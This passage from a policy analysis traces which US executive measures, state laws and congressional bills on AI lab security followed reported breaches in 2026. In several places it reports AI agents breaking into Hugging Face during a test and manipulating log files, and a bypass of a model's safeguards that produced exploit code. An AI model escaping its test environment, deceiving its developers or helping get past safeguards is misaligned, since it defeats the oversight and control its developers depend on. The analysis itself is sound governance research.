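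Bloomberg described a shift from threatening AI companies with punishment to offering them incentives. A reasonable argument for incentives is that a company that expects a fine may look less hard for its own failures, and Anthropic found the failures it disclosed by looking for them. Aviation regulators have long encouraged pilots to report mistakes by offering limited protection from penalties. But that approach works within a system of binding safety rules, and a lab that faces no penalties has little to gain from protection against them.

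Michael also described progress at the November meeting on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents. No final text followed in the next three weeks.

On 3 December, administration officials met the Accord's signatories and agreed on a timetable. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The White House said the controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report published by CNA.

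That wording describes the summer's failures almost exactly, and it is the closest thing to a rule against them that the administration has published. The dates also make the promises easier to check, because by February outsiders can ask which companies have named an auditor. The White House's statement, as reported, contains no penalty for missing a date.

*United States*, a November summary by Baker McKenzie lawyer Tam, describes the federal safeguards as largely voluntary and notes that the bipartisan proposals for mandatory audits and incident reports had not become law. Nothing made public by early December changes that. The Force had issued neither a binding reporting rule nor an interim recommendation for one.

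### The four tests

The failures score better on the tests than any of the thefts do. The table compares the main federal responses, including the reporting requirement the Force is still studying.

| Response | Order | Attribution | Fit | Independence | Binding on labs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC investigation | Fails for Hugging Face, if Axios is right | Unclear | Unclear until it ends | Weak | Only a duty to answer questions |
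| White House Accord | Passes | Probable | Good for internal controls | Uncertain | No |
| Force's demand for disclosure | Passes | Passes | Good for late disclosure, poor for isolation | Fairly strong | No stated penalty |
| Voluntary incident practices | Passes | Unclear | Good | Doubtful, since drafting probably began earlier | No |
| Reporting duty under study | Would pass | Passes, on Clayton's remarks | Depends on the text | Weak | Not yet a rule |

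The verdict is "no link" because no mandate followed, but that understates the political effect. Within about three months of the attack on Hugging Face, these incidents led to an industry-wide pledge, demands from senior officials and a formal study of a legal duty, whereas the 2023 forum breach led to one question in a senators' letter.

The evidence that the breaches prompted Washington's response is strong but not uniform. Clayton tied mandatory reporting to the visa applications, and Bloomberg reported that the Force followed public alarm over a series of breaches by AI models. In his announcement, as the Associated Press quoted it, Trump spoke of keeping America in the lead and protecting the interests of its people. He may have had the breaches in mind without wanting to say so.

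Independence would be the hardest test for a future reporting duty to pass. In June, before the July attack on Hugging Face, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to make frontier developers report security breaches and dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists theft of weights and attempts by a model to evade human oversight among the events the bill would cover. So the idea did not come from the attack, even if the administration took an interest only afterwards. If the Force recommends a similar duty and the government adopts it, the most likely verdict is "contributed".

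Break-ins by AI agents also make it harder to tell what caused the government's response. A stolen file shows that a lab's security is poor but reveals little about how capable the model is, while an agent that breaks into a company shows both. Officials who react to it may be responding to the lab's failure of control, as a breach-driven account would have it, or to the discovery that AI can now do this, as Aschenbrenner would expect. The reporting duty under study is consistent with either explanation. A rule that required better isolation of agents during tests would be stronger evidence that officials were responding to the breaches, while one that restricted models according to their hacking ability would better support Aschenbrenner's explanation.

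## Federal executive action on lab security and what prompted it

Presidents and their departments had been making agreements, orders and rules for AI companies for more than three years before the Super Intelligence Force existed. Tracing those measures to their causes is a way to check whether the cases so far missed a breach that led to a rule. No such breach turned up. One measure did bind a frontier lab within hours, but its apparent cause was a safeguard bypass.

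| Measure | Date | Did it bind AI developers? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | July 2023 | No | Never became law |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Yes, to report on their protections | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | It would have | Unenforced from May 2025, repealed in November 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | No | Led to the review framework |
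| National security memorandum NSPM-11 | 5 June 2026 | No, it instructs agencies | No repeal announced |
| Commerce Department letter | 12 June 2026 | Yes, Anthropic only | Withdrawn on 30 June |
| Review framework | August 2026 | Not formally | Agreed with companies but unpublished |
| Rule on remote access to chips | November 2026 | Only as users or suppliers of chips | In force |

### The commitments of 2023 and Executive Order 14110

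In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House, among other things, to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights. They would limit access to staff whose jobs required it and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. The commitments were voluntary and carried no legal penalty for falling short.

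President Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. It required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report who held the weights and "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights". The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any model was publicly known to have used at the time. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, so companies could not decline to report.

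However, the order fell just short of a security mandate. It required developers to describe their protections but not to improve them, so a lab with weak defences could comply by reporting them accurately. Labs also didn't have to report break-ins, so the order would probably not have revealed the OpenAI forum breach even if it had been in force at the time.

The forum breach came before both measures, but as far as anyone knows it can't have prompted them, because OpenAI had not yet disclosed it. The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights is a more plausible trigger, because it was public by March 2023 and the promise in the commitments to guard unreleased weights fits it fairly well. But neither the commitments nor the order mentions the leak, and Biden presented the order as a response to the risks of AI in general, from fraud to national security. The verdict for both breaches is "no link".

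President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He had campaigned on repealing it as an obstacle to innovation. The revocation ended the only federal reporting duty that covered the protection of weights, even though the forum breach had been public for six months and prosecutors had charged Linwei Ding with stealing Google's secrets ten months earlier. However, the clause on weights was a small part of a very long order, and there is no sign that anyone in the new administration considered it separately.

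### The Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule covered which countries could buy advanced chips, but BIS also added a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". A model is closed-weight if its developer has not published the weights, and dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications.

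A company would have needed a licence, or an exception, to send such weights out of the country. The rule also set security conditions for storing them abroad, to stop labs from copying their best models to poorly defended foreign data centres. This was the closest the federal government had come to a binding security standard for weights. But because it was an export rule, it would have done much less to protect weights on servers inside the United States. *AI 2027* describes a theft from servers there.

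The rule's stated goal was to keep advanced models away from malicious actors while giving responsible foreign users access, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (Scheetz, Shane and Lapin, 2025). The official summary refers to national security and foreign policy, not to any theft. The forum breach and Ding's indictment both became public in 2024, before the rule, but nobody took model weights in either case. The rule also extended chip controls that BIS had been building up since 2022. The verdict is again "no link".

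No company ever had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to apply, BIS began to rescind it and told its officials not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal repeal took another 18 months.

### Executive Order 14409 and the arrival of Mythos

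For about a year after that, the Trump administration showed little interest in supervising AI developers. It changed course after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to a law-firm summary published by Mondaq (2026), the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June was prompted by models that can find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

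Trump's officials had argued for weeks about how strict the order should be. In May, they scrapped a draft that would have required 90 days of testing before a model's release, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Its replacement, Executive Order 14409, provides for voluntary testing of up to 30 days.

The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, ties the 30 days to the release to partners, which may come well before the public gets the model. Several accounts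 instead describe the period as 30 days before public release.

The order's cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements are meant to protect a developer's model while the government has access to it. That is a sensible precaution, since the Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details about many companies' models would make federal systems a tempting target. The requirements do not oblige any lab to improve its own defences. Most of the order's other instructions are about defending government networks and finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them.

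Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. He did so about six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The instruction is aimed at criminals who direct an agent at a target, so it doesn't fit a lab that loses control of its own test.

Section 3 of the order ends with a clause that rules out reading the section "to authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute anyway, and the order cites no particular statute. The clause applies only to Section 3, so officials remain free to use any power to license models that they can find elsewhere.

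The timing fits one breach, the Discord group's access to Mythos Preview, which became public on 21 April, six weeks before the order. But the order mentions no breach, and nothing in it would have stopped outsiders from exploiting a contractor's access. Its general aims include protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", which could refer to distillation, to Ding or to no specific case. None of its instructions to agencies puts that aim into practice at the labs.

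The unauthorised access therefore has no link to the order. The model's capabilities explain the order much better, and Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted this pattern. Officials became interested in frontier labs when one of them built something with obvious military uses. He expected a security crackdown, but so far officials had asked for early access to the models instead.

#### The accompanying memorandum

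Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which is mainly about giving national security staff the best AI models. It comes closer to addressing lab security than the order does. The Congressional Research Service reports that the memorandum directs the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technology. That work could include shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support.

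A lab can decline this help, unlike the contract requirements in *AI 2027*. The Congressional Research Service's account does not link the memorandum to a breach, and the memorandum is not a security mandate because it is an instruction to agencies.

### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an export licence. He did so in an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to privately notify one company that a particular export now requires a licence.

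The letter covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public a few days earlier. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was. This applied even to its own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg, which had seen a copy of the letter, reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

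Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm. According to another law-firm article on Mondaq (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check every user's nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

For a short time, the effect inside Anthropic was harsher than anything *AI 2027* describes. In that fictional scenario, the White House gives OpenBrain two months to get security clearances for everyone working on its models. Lutnick barred all of Anthropic's foreign staff from its two best models in one evening, regardless of their records.

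#### What prompted the letter

Lutnick gave no specific reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other companies' public models could also find.

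On 30 June Anthropic gave a fuller account, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. In one case, the Amazon researchers who found the bypass had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. That sounds more serious than Anthropic's first statement, though one demonstration may still have given attackers little they didn't already have. The administration believed that Amazon had raised its concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

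Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, would not confirm to a House committee in July a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. Both accounts can be true, because a complaint could have prompted the evaluation, which could then have led to the letter.

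No account attributes the letter to a theft or an intrusion. No agency is known to have ordered anything after the Discord group got into Mythos Preview in April. In June, a paying customer's researchers showed a gap in the safeguards of Fable 5, a public model, and the government shut off foreign access within days. The cases differ in scale, since Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, while the Discord group was small and apparently harmless. Even so, officials seem to have cared more about what a model might do for its users than about whether someone had got past the company's security.

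Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The label had nothing to do with a security failure, but the dispute may also have made officials quicker to punish Anthropic. It can't be the whole explanation, because two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute, to hold back a model.

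#### How the controls ended

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. On 30 June he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. S&P Global later described the reversal as partial, which appears to be out of date.

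Anthropic had by then added a safeguard that blocked the behaviour Amazon reported. It had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to tell officials about any malicious activity. Thomas and colleagues reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments.

That last arrangement, a promise to report malicious activity backed by the threat of losing foreign customers, works much like a reporting duty with a sanction. It is probably the closest thing to a security mandate that the executive branch has obtained from a frontier lab since 2023. But it applies only to Anthropic, and the government obtained it after a bypass, not a breach. "Malicious activity" may also mean only customers who misuse the models, not intruders who steal from the company.

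#### Whether the letter was lawful

Lutnick relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation meant to keep American technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers quickly doubted both legal grounds. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide ban on these grounds unprecedented, because the regulation is tied to particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country, including Canada.

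A more basic problem is that using a model may not be an export at all. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the technology itself doesn't move. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over some kinds of remote access, which suggests its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

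The government could reply that distillation lets a customer extract much of a model through its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Export rules exempt the finished version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a model's answers probably aren't controlled exports just because they can be used for distillation.

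The essay treats direct access to weights, by contrast, as probably a real release of technology. BIS would therefore have a stronger legal basis for ordering a lab to keep foreign nationals away from its weights than it had for telling Anthropic to refuse their questions. Such an order would be a real security duty, and BIS might be able to impose it without a new law. There is no public evidence that BIS has done so.

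Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the letter set aside. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether he had the power to impose them. Members of Congress also questioned the action. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, described it as a significant new use of export powers with consequences for the whole industry.

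#### The letter on the four tests

If Amazon's report is taken as the cause of the letter, the order of events is right, since officials knew of the bypass before they acted. Anthropic and the administration both attribute the letter to the report, though Lutnick did not name a cause in it and Kessler was evasive. The letter is a poor match for the problem, because an American criminal could use the same bypass as a foreign one, and the letter left Americans free to use the model. Anthropic shut Americans out only because it could not tell them apart from foreign users. It is uncertain whether the government would have acted without the report, given the model's abilities and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon.

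The bypass therefore "contributed" to the letter, if we generously count a ban on serving foreigners as a duty to protect a system. The verdict for the thefts and intrusions at AI companies is "no link".

### The framework nobody can read

On 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI said officials had asked it to do so. No law required it to delay a broad launch, but a competitor had just lost its two best products overnight. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

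Meanwhile, officials were writing the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 had called for. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not publish it. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) argued that the White House did not have to share a document widely just because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The companies at a 4 August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who would get early access to them.

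Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this amounts to compulsory licensing. In the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), he concedes that no single step creates a licence. But he says the government now has a secret standard and has shown that it can take a model off the market, and that OpenAI has waited for approval before a launch, so companies know what might happen if they refuse to take part. His *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare in October, repeated the charge while the framework was still unpublished.

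Kessler gave this argument some support. Asked by a congressman how the government could make the next lab come forward, he replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that companies now knew this. He described the programme as voluntary, but by reminding companies of the penalty for staying out, he did not really leave them a choice.

Licensing may be the wrong word for this. A licensing law applies to everyone and gives applicants published criteria, a deadline and usually a right of appeal. The pressure on labs depends on a contested reading of export law, and it could disappear if a court rejects that reading or a new Commerce Secretary loses interest. Conner makes the same complaint, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with disclosure and review by the courts. On the day it received the letter, Anthropic similarly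 said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

Even if Conner is right, requiring a licence to release a model is different from requiring the lab that built it to be secure. As far as outsiders can tell, the framework covers how dangerous a model is and who may use it first, so a lab could pass that review and still keep its weights on a badly defended server. Because the text is secret, it might contain security conditions that nobody has described.

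The timing doesn't suggest a link to the summer's containment failures either. Trump ordered the framework in early June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Officials finished it about two weeks after OpenAI identified itself as the source of the attack, so they had time to respond to it in the framework. But in September, Axios found that the framework still had no public standard for reporting such incidents, and the public evidence doesn't show that the attack influenced it.

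### The end of the control on weights

Two later measures are separate from the Force's work and the voluntary White House Accord. The first, Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It puts no obligations on private companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). It also gives the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which could change what existing AI laws cover if Congress adopted it.

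The other measure, which is binding, put new limits on remote access to advanced chips. BIS introduced it on 19 November. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips had been able to rent time on them in data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. They must also be able to show how the data centre checks its customers.

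In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS explained the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing chip controls and did not mention lab security. A lab that operates data centres abroad may have to comply, but only because it handles chips. The rule does not regulate how the lab protects its models, so it is not a security mandate, and none of the breaches is linked to it.

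The same document repealed the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this removed the export control on model weights, which had stayed in the regulations, unenforced, since May 2025. BIS had promised the repeal long before, and it changed nothing in practice. Still, it took effect ten days after Fireworks published its updated notice about stolen customer data and models, and five weeks after the arrest at OpenAI. If those events had made officials want binding rules on weights, they could have revised and enforced the existing control instead of repealing it.

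## State laws, bills in Congress and the EU AI Act

After that repeal, no general federal rule covered how AI developers protect their weights. In early December 2026, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act were the two laws in force that bound frontier labs on weight security. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators had settled the text of all four before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and none is known to be a response to a breach at an AI company. Several proposals in Congress cite the attack, but none had become law by early December.

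In the table, "own standard" means that the company writes the security plan and the law then holds it to that plan.

| Measure | Duty to protect weights | Must a developer report stolen weights if nobody is hurt? | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yes, reasonable protections | Yes, if the theft clearly raised the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeats | Vetoed in September 2024 | Catastrophic risk |
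| California SB 53 | Yes, own standard | No | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 | Catastrophic risk, after an expert report |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, own standard | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Starts 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, own standard, with outside audits | No | 72 hours | $3 million for repeats | Enacted; first duties start 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risk |
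| FRONTIER Act | Yes, with a federal minimum | Yes | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day | Bill, under revision | AI's threats to security, safety and jobs |
| S. 5601 | No, only a duty to report on protections | Yes | 72 hours for acute risks | Unclear, probably lost contracts | Bill, in committee | Theft by foreign adversaries |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, an "adequate level" | Unclear in the Act, yes under its Code of Practice | "Without undue delay"; 5 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Systemic risk |

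### California's first attempt

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, became the strictest American bill on lab security to reach a governor. It would have required developers to set up reasonable technical, administrative and physical protections against unauthorised access before training a model that cost more than $100 million. The protections would have had to account for "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for patient, well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. Developers would also have had 72 hours to tell the state's Attorney General about a theft, leak or escape of model weights that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

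The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, about eight weeks after the New York Times revealed the breach of OpenAI's internal forum and nearly six months after prosecutors charged Linwei Ding. These disclosures were not enough to get the mandate enacted, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but objected that the bill selected models by cost and size instead of by how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security.

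Wiener's February draft already required protections against the theft of model weights when neither the forum breach nor Ding's copying was public, so those two cases can't have given him the idea either. The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in March 2023 came early enough to have influenced the bill, but its findings did not mention the leak. They were about the weapons and cyberattacks that future models might make possible.

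### Publishing security practices and having them

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they published their report in June 2025. Wiener drew on it for SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The law applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

Each of these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The company must also implement and follow the framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

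California's SB 53 is a security mandate because it requires labs to describe their defences and keep them at least as strong as described. President Biden's 2023 executive order asked labs only for the description. But under SB 53 each company still decides what to promise, so a lab that promised only enough security to stop ordinary criminals could comply and still have its model weights stolen by a foreign state.

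A reasonable argument for this approach is that attack methods change quickly, so a legislature that wrote detailed technical rules in 2025 might have required the wrong defences by 2027. Published promises also let customers, journalists and rival labs compare companies. But the risk of a penalty for breaking promises gives companies a reason to promise little. The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a framework.

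New York and Illinois followed California closely, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a comparison by the policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Illinois adds independent audits, which make it harder for a company to publish a good plan and ignore it. However, an auditor who checks whether a lab kept to its plan need not judge whether the plan was good enough.

No known theft is linked to SB 53. The forum breach and Ding's indictment both came before the law, but neither involved the model weights that its security provision covers. The law also clearly had origins in SB 1047 and the academics' report.

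### Theft that hurts nobody

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovery, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to model weights, or theft of them, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

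That condition excludes nearly every theft when a report would be most useful. Copying a file does not injure anyone, and any harm comes later, if somebody uses the stolen model for an attack. Investigators may never trace that attack to the theft. If the fictional theft in *AI 2027* happened to a real lab in California, the company would have no duty under this provision to report it the next day.

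New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill that December. The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline but uses a narrower definition like California's. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws generally require actual harm before an incident is reportable. Almost a year and a half after the forum breach became public, negotiators had weakened the provision that best fits the predicted theft.

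Without some threshold, a lab might have to file a report each time an employee opened a folder without permission. SB 1047 had avoided this by covering only incidents that raised the risk of serious harm, so an injury condition was not the only way to keep trivial reports away from officials.

Axios reported that existing state laws did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, probably because California treats a loss of control over a model as reportable only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can be reportable even if no one is hurt. That category might have applied. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* describes a letter in which ten House members said the agents had manipulated log files. But the law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, and the deception must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.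 OpenAI could have disputed whether the incident was reportable on either ground.

The July attack also has no link to the Illinois law, SB 315, which the legislature had passed by early June and which needed only the governor's signature. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the law was enacted in July and that its disclosure requirements start on 1 January 2027. Mills also reports that Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September to advance independent oversight and explore a "kill switch" for AI. That order came after the attack, but exploring a kill switch does not require labs to do anything.

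### What Congress was considering before the July attack

On 12 June 2025, four House members introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would direct the NSA to write an AI security "playbook" to protect American technology from foreign adversaries, according to *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, 2025). Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version. PYMNTS reports that the playbook would cover model weight protection, insider threats, network access control and counter-espionage, and that the NSA would have to report to the congressional intelligence committees within 180 days of enactment.

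The playbook fits the weaknesses in the OpenAI and Google cases well, but labs could ignore it, so the bill would not create a security mandate even if Congress passed it. The sponsors' announcement, as carried in Giant FM's *U.S. Senators Young, Kelly Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, refers in general terms to "theft or sabotage by foreign actors".

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 would require developers to report theft of model weights, whether or not anyone was injured. The Commerce Department would decide which models were capable enough to be covered. For the most serious incidents, Commerce would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders, according to Gladewater Mirror. Moran's stated reason was that the government needs to know when something goes wrong with a highly capable system.

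Two other House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a much broader draft on 4 June 2026. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is injured. Large developers would have to "write, implement, comply with, and publicly post" a framework covering the security of their weights, according to a summary from Trahan's office. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, audit the measures that protect weights.

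The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which would probably include SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. For weight security alone, this could be worthwhile, because the federal definition covers thefts that the state laws leave out. But states would lose the power to correct the federal rule if it proved weak. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a broader ten-year ban on state AI laws, so even the narrower version was likely to meet resistance.

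FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* quotes Trahan saying that the threats AI poses to "our national security, our safety, and our workforce" were growing daily, and Obernolte stressing how quickly the technology was advancing. Neither statement mentions a breach, though the Discord group's access to Anthropic's Mythos model had become public six weeks earlier.

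### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of the June draft as a bill on 23 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. OpenAI had concluded three days earlier that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so comparing the bill with the draft gives some indication of what the attack changed.

#### What changed between June and July

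The weights clause stayed the same. Since it was already in the June draft, the attack cannot have prompted it. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) differs from the draft in several other ways:

- Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days.
- The definition of catastrophic risk now covers help with making or releasing a cyber weapon, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.
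- Some deception by a model against its developer is now reportable.
- The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use.

All four changes could be responses to the attack, but each has another plausible explanation. New York and Illinois had already chosen 72 hours, and California's law already covered deception. Mythos had put cyber weapons on Washington's agenda in April. The emergency power may have resulted more from the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic and the later calls for a proper legal process.

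The timing also suggests that the attack was not the main cause. The bill's text is dated 22 July, two days after OpenAI identified itself as the source. In two days, legislators could change a deadline but probably could not design a long emergency-order procedure with written findings and criteria for lifting an order. They might have started when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, although nobody outside OpenAI then had a clear reason to see it as a frontier lab's failure.

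#### A standard the company does not write

The bill's main difference from the state laws is that the government would set minimum security standards, so a lab could no longer comply by setting low standards for itself. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days, including requirements on cybersecurity for unpublished weights.

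Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether their framework and risk controls are adequate. The organisation would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident.

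The fines would also grow with delay, because each day of a continuing violation counts separately, at up to $1 million a day. A lab that hid a theft of weights for 15 months, the length of time OpenAI's forum breach stayed out of the news, could in theory owe more than $400 million. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the June draft's similar daily penalty might still be less strict than the state laws, which don't clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine a day. That could matter if a state found many separate violations on the same day, but the federal penalty looks much harsher for one long concealment.

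#### Which past incidents it would have covered

The bill would have made few of the known security failures reportable as critical safety incidents. Neither the intruder in OpenAI's forum nor Ding took model weights, the Discord group apparently had no access to Mythos's weights, and distillation can be done without them. Fireworks did lose weights, but it is not a frontier developer.

The attack on Hugging Face would very likely be reportable, because the bill covers "loss of control" of a frontier model even if no one is injured. Anthropic's three breaches of outside organisations probably would be too. The 20 incomplete visa applications are a harder case, because the bill's list of definitions does not include "loss of control".

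The weights clause covers the kind of theft that people fear, but none of the thefts or access failures at frontier labs that had become public. This is some evidence that breaches did not drive the bill. Legislators reacting to the forum breach or the Ding case would probably have made the theft of technical secrets reportable, and those reacting to the Discord group would have covered unauthorised use of a restricted model.

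*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that, by 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would expand incident reporting. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Trahan has a reason to wait, because Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress.

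### Bills and letters that followed the attack

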